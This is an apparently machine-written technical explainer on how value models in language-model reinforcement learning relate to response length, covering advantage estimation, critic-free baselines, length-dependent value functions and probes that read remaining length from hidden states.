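# Value models as predictors of response length in language model reinforcement learning

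## How a value model takes part in training a language model

A value model, or critic, is a neural network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside a language model. Given a prompt and an unfinished answer, it predicts how much reward is still to come. The training procedure compares this prediction with the reward the answer receives, then makes the answer's tokens (words and word pieces) more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. The critic is usually no longer needed after training, and users receive only the language model.

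The value model's input is a partly written answer, which contains clues about how much has been written and how much is left. Either may correlate with the answer's final reward, so a value model that learns to predict reward may also learn to predict length. Whether this makes the language model write longer or shorter answers depends on how the update uses the value model's predictions.

### Tokens as actions

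*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state s_t is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the answer tokens written so far. The action is the next token, y_t. The policy, written π, is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Adding that token to the prefix gives the next state. The answer ends when the policy draws a special end token or reaches the length cap, the maximum number of tokens allowed in training. An answer of T tokens therefore takes T decisions, and T is not fixed in advance because each decision includes whether to stop.

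Reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward r_t as 0 for every token before the last, and r_T as R, the score of the finished answer. That score comes either from a reward model, a network trained on human or AI preferences, or from a verifier, a program that marks the answer right or wrong by checking it against a known solution or running tests. The discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less in other applications, is normally 1 for language models, so the reward still to come is the same R from every position in the answer.

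In early systems, part of the reward instead built up token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, added a small penalty at each token for diverging from the model that training started from (a Kullback–Leibler, or KL, penalty). Many later set-ups for reasoning tasks omit this penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods.

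*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of three stages. First, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. Then the reward model or verifier scores each answer, and the critic makes a prediction for each prefix. The last stage uses these numbers to update both the policy and the critic. The critic and the reward model are usually both language models that output a single number. The reward model scores finished answers and stays frozen, while the critic predicts that score before the answer is finished. The critic has to keep learning because the right prediction changes whenever the policy does. The InstructGPT team started their critic from a copy of the reward model.

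### From predictions to advantages

With a single reward at the end, the quantity that the critic should predict is the value of a prefix:

V(s_t) = E[R | s_t]

The value of a partial answer is the average reward over all the ways the current policy might finish it. If a verifier awards 1 or 0, the value is the probability of success. In the simplest form of training, the critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the reward the answer eventually earns. The prediction that minimises this error is the average reward defined above. *TPPO* (2026), a method for reasoning models, begins its description of the critic with the same squared error. An answer of T tokens supplies T training examples, all with the answer's reward, R, as their target.

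The next ingredient is the temporal-difference error, which compares the prediction before a token with the prediction after it:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

No reward follows the end token, so the value after it is 0. When reward comes only at the end and γ = 1, the error for any earlier token is the change in the critic's prediction when that token arrives. The error for the last token is R minus the critic's final prediction.

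Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better a token did than expected. Their estimator, GAE for short, adds up the errors from the current token onwards with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^(T−t)δ_T

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. With γ and λ both at 1, every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

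A_t = [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s_t)

With λ = 0, only the first error remains, and the critic's next prediction replaces the reward, which is called bootstrapping. Intermediate values of λ mix the two.

In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 6 × 7?", and the policy answers "40 + 2" followed by the end token. A verifier computes the sum and gives the response a reward of R = 1. The critic's predictions just before each of the four tokens are 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

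| Token | Prediction before it | Temporal-difference error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1625 |
| + | 0.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.075 |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.65 |
| end | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

At λ = 1 each advantage is 1 minus the prediction, so every token of this correct answer becomes more likely. At λ = 0.5 the plus sign becomes less likely, because the critic's prediction dropped from 0.7 to 0.3 when it appeared. If the drop was right, this is useful because it identifies a poor step from which the policy recovered. Such token-by-token credit is the main reason to use a critic. But if the true value after "40 +" was still 0.7, the plus sign did no harm, and with the correct prediction its advantage at λ = 0.5 would have been +0.125. The wrong prediction then reversed the sign of the plus sign's update. At λ = 1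 the same mistake alters only the advantage of the next token, the "2", and such errors cancel on average.

### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone

The policy update follows the sum of A_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) over all tokens. The gradient ∇log π(y_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make the token y_t more likely, and the advantage A_t sets the sign and size of the move. At λ = 1, the critic only supplies a baseline, which is a number subtracted from the reward.

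Take any baseline b(s_t) that depends only on the prefix. Averaged over the tokens that the policy might draw at that point, its contribution is

Σ_y π(y | s_t) b(s_t) ∇log π(y | s_t) = b(s_t) Σ_y ∇π(y | s_t) = b(s_t) ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because π times the gradient of log π is the gradient of π. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

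The decision whether to stop is a numerical example of this. Suppose that at some prefix the policy ends the answer with probability 0.4 and continues with probability 0.6, and that a single weight, fed through a logistic function, controls the choice. As that weight increases, the log-probability of stopping changes at a rate of 0.6 and that of continuing at a rate of −0.4. A baseline of 10 therefore contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 from stopping and 0.6 × (−0.4) × 10 = −2.4 from continuing. These contributions sum to zero, as they would for any other baseline.

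The baseline need not be accurate. Schulman and colleagues prove in their 2015 paper that the λ = 1 estimator introduces no bias, however poor the critic is. A good baseline reduces noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains it as a control variate, a known quantity that one subtracts from an estimate to make it less noisy without changing its average. A baseline may include elapsed position (the number of answer tokens already written) or a network's forecast of the remaining length, because both can be computed from the prefix.

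A baseline cannot safely use the actual total length of the sampled answer, because that length depends on tokens still to come. In the stopping example, subtracting a larger number from answers that continue than from answers that stop would push the policy towards stopping. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the general rule that a baseline can use extra information if that information is statistically independent of the current token, given the prefix. A reference solution to the problem meets this condition, but the answer's later tokens and eventual score do not. Because of a similar concern, Schulman and colleagues computed advantages before updating the critic on the new answers. A critic that had memorised those answers could eliminate the learning signal.

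### Where the argument gives way

The first case where the cancellation fails is when λ is below 1. The advantage then includes the critic's predictions at later prefixes, which contain the token being judged. These predictions partly replace the reward instead of serving as a baseline, so the critic's errors can bias the update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that larger batches reduce the noise in the update but not the bias.

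Experiments disagree on how much this harms training. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference data with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, a deliberately easy test. One of their set-ups was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99. After they limited the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards and trained it on actual outcomes, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, though accuracy on held-out problems declined after an early peak. The harm thus seems to come from combining a low λ with a bad critic, as the theory predicts.

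In a second departure, many implementations rescale the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues object that when the policy is nearly optimal and the remaining advantages are small, the division amplifies estimation noise into a full-sized update. They also note that subtracting the average can turn a small positive advantage negative. The division seems the more serious problem, because subtracting a fixed constant from every advantage would be a harmless baseline. The division also makes the size of the policy's step depend partly on the critic's accuracy. Length normalisation, which divides an answer's loss by its number of tokens, also introduces a quantity that depends on later tokens.

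Then there is clipping. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, reuses each batch of answers for several updates. It tracks the ratio ρ_t between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and for each token it maximises

min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

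where ε is a small number such as 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. The sign of the advantage decides which limit applies, and the baseline helps to decide the sign. On the first update from a batch every ratio is 1 and nothing changes. On later updates the clip removes some tokens from the average and keeps others, so the baseline's contributions no longer cancel exactly.

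This may hardly matter in preference training, where Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it made no meaningful difference. But in the test by Qi and colleagues, PPO's training reward collapsed even at λ = 1, and replacing its limit on the ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability prevented the collapse. The clipping rule can therefore determine whether training is stable, though the test does not show that the baseline's interaction with the clip caused the collapse.

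The baseline can affect training even when the update is exactly unbiased. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond variance reduction* that, for bandit problems, which involve a single decision, the choice of baseline can determine whether an algorithm converges. Changing the baseline doesn't change the expected step from a given policy, but the sequence of noisy steps can lead to a different policy. If the critic shares its weights with the policy, it can also affect the policy directly, because fitting the critic changes those weights.

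### Baselines without a critic

A method can also take its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of K answers, scores them, and gives every token of answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models, compares each answer with the others only:

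A_i = R_i − mean of the other K − 1 rewards

RLOO leaves the answer's own reward out of the baseline, so the baseline is independent of the tokens being judged and does not bias the gradient estimate. GRPO's mean includes that reward, which introduces a mild bias. Venkatraman and colleagues show that, before the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is always (K − 1)/K times RLOO's. If one of four answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of 0.75 under GRPO's centring and 1 under RLOO, while each failure gets −0.25 under GRPO's centring and −0.33 under RLOO. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43 here, raises the 0.75 to about 1.73. Because this divisor differs from prompt to prompt, it also changes how much each prompt counts in the update.

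On average, the leave-one-out baseline equals the value of the bare prompt, so it is in effect a critic's prediction from before the first token, held constant for the rest of the answer. Ahmadian and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that when only the whole text receives a reward, it can be treated as a single action. Such a group baseline cannot vary within an answer according to how many tokens have been written or how many remain.

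Critics were standard in early reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually as a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because of the memory and computation it required, and because a reward given only on the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. After DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, showed strong results, most open-source developers also dropped the critic, as Wei and colleagues recount.

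In 2026 several groups returned to value models. *Bringing Value Models Back* proposed a value model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value, and *Start Classifying* treated value prediction as a classification problem. Qi and colleagues, using one answer per prompt, matched or beat a group method that used 16. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the value model generally helps when each update uses few answers and that the benefit shrinks as batches grow. On long command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours, about a quarter of GRPO's 342.

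As critics come back into use, two questions about length need separate evidence. One is whether a critic's predictions carry information about length, and the other is whether training with that critic makes the policy's answers longer or shorter. A critic that encodes length does not necessarily change it. At λ = 1, without rescaling or clipping, a critic that only forecast remaining length would make the updates noisier but leave their expected direction unchanged. Longer answers after training with a critic also do not prove that the critic encodes length, since the reward itself may favour long answers.

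## When a correct value function depends on length

Even a perfect critic could give different values to two prefixes that differ only in how much text is likely to follow. The correct value can depend on length because of a penalty on each token, a discount on later rewards, a cap on total length, or a correlation between length and correctness. A trained critic that responds to length is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

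In the formulas below, e is the elapsed position and n is the remaining length in tokens, so the total length is e + n. A critic can in principle count e from the prefix, but it can only predict n. At the same elapsed position, the expected remaining length is much shorter for an answer that is about to state its result than for one that has just restarted its calculation.

### A penalty on every token

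The simplest case is the KL penalty that the InstructGPT team subtracted from the reward. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, used the same arrangement to train reasoning models with PPO. Each token y_k costs

β log(π(y_k | s_k) / π_ref(y_k | s_k))

where π_ref is the frozen model from which training started and β sets the strength of the penalty. The cost of a single token can be negative, because the policy sometimes draws a token that it rates as less likely than the reference model does. Averaged over all the tokens that the policy might draw, the cost is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which is never negative. The value of a prefix at γ = 1 is the expected final reward minus the expected sum of these costs over the rest of the answer. If the divergence averages d per token, then

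V(s_t) ≈ E[R | s_t] − β d E[n | s_t]

Ye and colleagues started with β = 0.05. If d is 0.02 (an invented figure), each token incurs a penalty of 0.001. The value of a prefix is then 0.4 below its expected final reward when 400 tokens remain, and 0.1 below it when 100 remain. The formula does not include the number of tokens already written, because penalties already incurred are not part of the reward still to come. When the total length is certain, the value rises by 0.001 with each token written. This rise cancels the token's penalty, so the temporal-difference error is zero.

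The approximation is accurate when the divergence is spread evenly across tokens. If the policy differs from the reference model at only a few kinds of token, the remaining penalty depends on how many of those tokens are still to come, which n only roughly approximates. The term is zero at the start of training, when the policy is a copy of the reference model and d is 0.

Ye and colleagues argued from this formula that the KL penalty could stop a model from learning to reason at length. To compensate, they added a length reward of −C/T, where T is the total length and C is 1,000, and weighted it at 0.2 and correctness at 0.8. Lengthening a response from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises the weighted length reward by 0.2, compared with only 0.05 for going from 2,000 to 4,000. Since the KL penalty grows in proportion to length, this reward can offset it more easily for short answers than for long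 ones.

The experiments fit the argument only in part. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on competition mathematics, did not write longer answers when the reward was for correctness alone. When the length reward was added, it wrote longer answers and began to backtrack and check its work. But both runs kept the KL penalty, so the comparison does not show that the penalty had kept its answers short. Under a correctness reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer answers in mathematics but not in coding, so a KL penalty does not always prevent answers from getting longer.

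Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* because they varied the KL term itself. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, the runs without a KL term produced longer answers and higher benchmark scores than the runs with one.

The value function includes the KL term if training subtracts it from the reward, but not if training adds it directly to the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the first as the usual practice, while GRPO does the second. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer GRPO for long reasoning, since a penalty in the reward accumulates over the answer and "may implicitly penalize the length of the response".

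The policy can still respond to a KL term in the loss. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation with GRPO, found that without the KL term, answer length fell at first and then drifted upwards. Most of the gain in translation quality came before the growth in length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on four problems that their model never solved, so every advantage was zero and only the KL term remained. Answers fell to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the lower KL penalty on short answers, but that explanation seems incomplete, because a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model already has zero divergence at any length.

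### A discount on later reward

With a discount factor below 1 and a single reward at the end, the value of a prefix is

V(s_t) = E[γⁿ R | s_t]

Some conventions use n − 1 as the exponent, which makes almost no difference. At γ = 0.999 and a guaranteed reward of 1, the value is about 0.90 with 100 tokens left and 0.37 with 1,000 left.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, work out what such an objective favours. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its successful answers average L tokens. For γ close to 1, its discounted value is approximately

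p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

For a policy that always succeeds in exactly 100 tokens, this approximation gives 0.901 at γ = 0.999, close to the exact value of 0.906. At 1,000 tokens, it gives 0.001, but the exact value is 0.368. The approximation therefore holds only when 1 − γ is small compared with 1/L.

L covers only successful answers. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000, so discounting does not penalize its length, while a KL penalty in the reward does. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting. Both put accuracy first and brevity second when they are weak enough, but they give different values to a prefix that is likely to lead to a long wrong answer.

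Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies and any γ sufficiently close to 1, the policy with the highest discounted value is the most accurate one or, if several are equally accurate, the one whose correct answers are shortest on average. With a lower γ, a less accurate policy can have a higher value. At γ = 0.999, a policy that is right 90% of the time in 1,000 tokens has a discounted value of 0.33, while one that is right 60% of the time in 200 tokens has a value of 0.49.

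They tested this by applying the discount to the reward in GRPO, without a critic, and counting only the tokens in the reasoning part of the answer. For each model, they chose the discount factor γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's answers shrank from 218 to 170 tokens and Llama 3 8B's from 125 to 109, with accuracy unchanged. Phi-4's answers to a harder set of olympiad problems shrank from 1,060 to 708 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 35.7%. When they varied γ on a smaller model, lower values reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

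Hu and colleagues report a worse result for PPO with a critic, where a γ below 1 shortened answers and made it hard to improve final performance. The results may differ because Ayoub and colleagues shortened the answers of models that already followed instructions, while Hu and colleagues started from base models whose accuracy and answer length grew together.

Discounting lowers the value of a delayed positive reward but raises the value of a delayed negative one. Fatemi and colleagues scored a wrong answer −0.5 in their PPO runs. With γ = 0.999, a certain failure would have a value of −0.45 with 100 tokens left and −0.18 with 1,000 left, so the correct value function would rate the longer failure higher. The same arithmetic can make length itself the prediction target. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a value model only on a constant penalty per token.

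### A cap on total length

An answer that has not stated its result when it reaches the length cap, M tokens, usually earns nothing, or a penalty. If the penalty is c, the value of a prefix is

V(s_t) = P(n ≤ M − e | s_t) × P(correct | s_t, n ≤ M − e) − c × P(n > M − e | s_t)

M − e is the room left before the cap. The remaining length is how much more the policy would write if there were no cap. The cap matters when the remaining length may exceed M − e.

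Suppose that the cap is 4,000 tokens and that, from a certain stage of a solution, the policy needs either 500 or 1,500 more tokens with equal probability. If it finishes, it is right 80% of the time. If it reaches this stage after 2,000 tokens, it will always finish, so the value is 0.8. After 3,000 tokens it will finish only half the time, so the value is 0.4 if a cut-off answer scores 0, or −0.1 if it scores −1. After 3,600 tokens it cannot finish, so the value is 0 or −1. The values differ only because of the number of tokens already used, since the quality of the reasoning and the expected number of tokens still needed are the same in all three cases.

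*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general theory using games and simulated robots. When a task has a fixed time limit, the value depends on both the situation and the time left. An agent that can't observe the time left can't distinguish the same situation at different times, a problem known as state aliasing. In one example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn without knowing the time left. In a pole-balancing task, PPO with the time left as an input learned that the expected return falls as the limit approaches, while standard PPO learned a constant estimate.

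Aliasing need not occur in a language model. Pardo and colleagues note that knowing the elapsed time is enough to avoid it if the limit never changes. A prefix contains every token written so far, so a critic that can count them can learn where the cap lies. If developers raise the cap partway through training, though, the correct value of the same prefix changes, and a critic fitted under the old cap will underestimate the value of long answers until it adapts.

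Pardo and colleagues also discuss time limits that exist only for convenience, such as those used to reset a simulated robot so that it sees more starting positions. For these limits, they recommend using the critic's prediction at the cut-off in place of the missing future reward, so that the correct value does not depend on the limit. A language model's developers decide whether its length cap is part of the task when they choose how to score unfinished answers.

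Developers often choose to penalise overlong answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, use truncation as the length penalty, giving no reward to any answer over the limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a harsher rule that scores overlong answers −1, lower than wrong ones. The rule was a response to early runs in which about 10% of the model's outputs were abnormally long and repetitive. Fatemi and colleagues gave −1 to answers without a boxed final result, so a response cut off before that point scored lower than one with a wrong result. Under either −1 penalty, a correct critic's prediction should fall sharply once a model gets stuck repeating itself, well before it reaches the cap.

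### Length as a clue to correctness

If the reward ignores length entirely, a correct value function can still vary with it, because long answers may be wrong more often. For a verifier that awards 1 or 0, and with no cap, discount or token cost,

V(s_t) = Σ_n P(n | s_t) × P(correct | n, s_t)

Suppose continuations under 2,000 tokens are correct 90% of the time and longer ones 30%. A prefix with an 80% chance of a short continuation has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If that chance is 20%, the value is 0.42.

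In tests of reasoning models, wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers on a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong ones 10,436. For Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. Phi-4's averages were nearly equal on multiple-choice science questions, at 383 and 406 tokens. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong answers to problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, contained 2.4 to 2.7 times as many characters as correct ones.

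Part of this gap comes from difficulty, since hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. A critic receives the prompt, so it can account for difficulty before the first token. For predictions within an answer, it is more relevant to compare several answers to the same problem. Song and Zheng report that correct answers were still shorter in most of these comparisons. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and ranked the answers by length. Accuracy tended to rise with length at first and then fall. On the MATH dataset, R1-Distill was most accurate on its second-shortest answer and DeepScaleR on its shortest. On GSM8K, R1-Distill was most accurate on its fourth-shortest. The value function may therefore have to predict lower values for both very short and very long answers.

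Across questions, Su and colleagues found a correlation between length and accuracy of −0.72 for R1-Distill on MATH but only −0.16 on GSM8K. Their limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer may have strengthened the MATH correlation. Wrong answers averaged 6,521 tokens, so many were probably cut off before giving a result. Length is also an imperfect sign of difficulty. R1-Distill averaged 6,500 tokens on MATH questions that both it and DeepScaleR always failed, but 7,387 on those that it always failed and DeepScaleR sometimes solved.

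All these studies measured total length, which is not available to a critic until the answer is finished. The number of tokens generated so far still provides some of the same information. Suppose 70 of 100 answers to a problem are correct, and 10 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones run past 5,000 tokens. The value before the first token is 0.7. Among the 30 answers still going at 5,000 tokens, only 10 are correct, so the average value has dropped to 0.33. A good forecast of remaining length could separate these 30 further, for example by identifying those that are close to a conclusion.

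A correct value function can depend on length even if length doesn't cause errors. Fatemi and colleagues point to dead ends, states from which a correct answer has become unlikely, which often take the form of endless repetition or a long detour. A policy in a dead end will probably write more and fail, so the dead end both lowers the correct value and increases the expected remaining length.

### Effects that pull in opposite directions

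A longer continuation can be more accurate and still have a lower value. Suppose the continuation from prefix A takes 100 tokens and has a 60% chance of being right. The continuation from prefix B takes 400 tokens, which include checking the work, and has a 90% chance. The table gives the correct value of each prefix under different training rules.

| Training rule | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
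| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| KL cost of 0.001 per token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discount factor of 0.999 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Cap with room for 300 more tokens | 0.60 | 0.00 |

B is better when only correctness counts. The KL penalty cancels the whole benefit of checking, the discount cancels most of it, and the cap makes checking useless. If the longer continuation instead had a lower chance of success than the short one, A would be better under all four rules.

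Elapsed position and remaining length can also have opposite effects on the value within one answer. Under a KL penalty, the value tends to rise as the answer proceeds because fewer penalties remain. Near a cap, or where long answers tend to be wrong, it tends to fall. If a critic's predictions drift downwards over an answer, it might be responding correctly to one of these last two conditions or it might be wrong, and a plot of its predictions against position is not enough to tell which.

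### With no explicit reason to predict length

The idea that critics predict length is hardest to support when γ = 1, there is no KL penalty, the verifier ignores length and no answer reaches the length cap. Under these conditions, the value is just the probability of success. A reward model that favours long answers would also make the value depend on length, but using this verifier rules that out.

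If two prefixes each have a 70% chance of success, both have a value of 0.7, even if one has 100 tokens left and the other has 10,000. A critic that gives them 0.8 and 0.6 is wrong. Remaining length should affect the prediction only as far as it helps predict correctness. It cannot help on a problem that the policy always or never solves, because the correct value is then 1 or 0 at every prefix.

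An experimenter could detect such an error by sampling many continuations from each prefix to estimate its chance of success, then comparing the critic's output across prefixes with equal estimated chances but different remaining lengths. No one appears to have published such a measurement.

Open-Reasoner-Zero comes close to these conditions in practice. Hu and colleagues trained it using PPO with a separate critic, set γ and λ to 1, used no KL term, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answer length and reward rose together in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Answers may have grown longer because longer reasoning earned more reward, but a discount or KL penalty cannot explain the growth.

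In these runs, longer answers may even have been more likely to be correct. Hu and colleagues tracked answers that contained words such as "wait" or "recheck" and found that the correct ones were longer than the average answer throughout training. This is weak evidence, because answers that include rechecking are likely to be long whether or not they are correct. But if the relation between length and correctness does change as the policy improves, a critic that learned early in training to predict lower values for longer answers would have to unlearn this.

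## Whether remaining length can be read from a model's hidden states

A critic's estimates can depend on remaining length, rightly or wrongly, only if the critic can predict that length from the prefix. Most critics are language models with a different output layer. A language model computes a hidden state for each token, a vector of several thousand numbers that each layer updates in turn. An ordinary language model converts the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, while a critic passes it through a value head, a small output layer that produces one number. If the vector already contains a prediction of remaining length, even a very simple head can use it.

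### Three meanings of "encode"

The claim that a critic encodes remaining length can mean three things. The first is that length is decodable, meaning that a simple function of the hidden states predicts it on new text. The second is that the critic's output varies with length, meaning that the critic tends to give different values to prefixes with different remaining lengths. The third is that the output causally depends on length, meaning that changing only the length information in the hidden states changes the value.

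As an invented example, suppose that a hidden state held only two numbers: the chance of success, p, and the expected remaining length in thousands of tokens, n. Length would be decodable from this state whatever the value head computed. A head that output p would not use n, but its output would still fall as n rose if longer remaining lengths went with lower chances of success. A head that output p − 0.1n would causally depend on length. But if p happened to rise by 0.1 with every extra thousand tokens, the two terms would cancel and the output would look unrelated to length.

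Most of the evidence on length comes from probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from the hidden states of a larger network, whose weights stay frozen. By itself, a successful probe shows only that the quantity can be decoded from those states.

### Predicting the number of tokens left

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers generated answers with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and recorded the hidden states after every token. At each position, a probe used these states to predict how many tokens were still to come. The probe was a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a probe can do very little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the hidden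 states must already contain the forecast in a simple form.

They compared the probe with two simpler predictors. The first always predicted the median remaining length in the test data, which has the lowest average error of any single number. The second used a separate linear probe to predict the total length from the state at the end of the prompt, then subtracted one for each token written, stopping at zero. In two of the seven datasets, the model had to count up or down between zero and a given number. The other five contained ordinary questions. The table gives the average errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens.

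| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
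| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in the other five. On a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the probe's error on GSM8K was 32.8 tokens, compared with 85.8 for the constant.

Where the probe beats the countdown, the hidden states in the middle of an answer seem to contain a revised forecast. But the countdown is a weak baseline, because it predicts zero remaining tokens once an answer outlasts its original forecast, even though such an answer will usually continue for a while. A predictor that made better use of the original forecast and the number of tokens already written would probably beat the countdown without any information about the answer's content. The gap of 7.4 tokens on GSM8K may therefore overstate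 how much the model's forecast changes in response to what it has written.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on remaining-token counts shuffled within each answer, so that a probe could learn an answer's average count but not how the count changed from token to token. The error on GSM8K was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the normal probe in the same run. The normal probe's accuracy thus comes mostly from tracking progress through an answer, and less from predicting whether the whole answer will be long.

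Answer length can be partly predicted before the model generates its first token. At the end of a GSM8K prompt, the probe's error for Llama's total answer length was 42.3 tokens, against 58.7 for the constant prediction. Much of this error is unavoidable because the model samples its answers at random. When the team drew ten answers to each prompt, an answer's length differed by 34.8 tokens on average from the median of the other nine. A regression on the prompt's length and words, without the hidden states, had an error of 50.5 tokens, which is about half of the probe's improvement over the constant prediction. So part of the probe's forecast reflects that some kinds of question get longer answers.

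The probes in the table used the states of all layers together, whereas a value head normally receives only the last layer. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the error of single-layer probes was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third of the network and levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. No single-layer probe did as well as the probe on all layers. A value head is therefore likely to predict length less precisely than the table suggests, at least before critic training changes the network.

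A probe trained on one kind of text often fails on another. When tested on a different dataset, probes trained on ordinary questions beat a constant prediction of that dataset's median in 29 of 44 tests, but probes trained on the counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe trained on Llama's long reasoning answers had an error of 107.9 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 70.2 for the constant prediction. A critic trained on a mixture of tasks might not find a single pattern in the hidden states that indicates a long remaining response in all the tasks.

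The tests also cover mostly short answers. The team limited answers to 1,024 tokens and excluded any that reached the limit, because their true length was unknown. For Llama, this removed under 1% of GSM8K answers but 31% to 37.5% of the long reasoning answers. The results therefore do not show whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict that an answer will hit a length cap, which is one of the cases where a critic's accuracy depends most on predicting length.

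### The jump at "Wait" and the steering test

A prediction of remaining length that only counted down would never rise, so Merzouk and colleagues looked for rises at the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they begin to correct themselves. They used Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because Llama never wrote the word there. "Wait" appeared 55 times in 1,287 answers. The predicted remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at those points and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens.

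With the earlier example's KL penalty of 0.001 per token, 73 extra tokens would lower the correct value by about 0.07 if the chance of success stayed the same. But that chance may also change, because a model that outputs "Wait" may have found an error.

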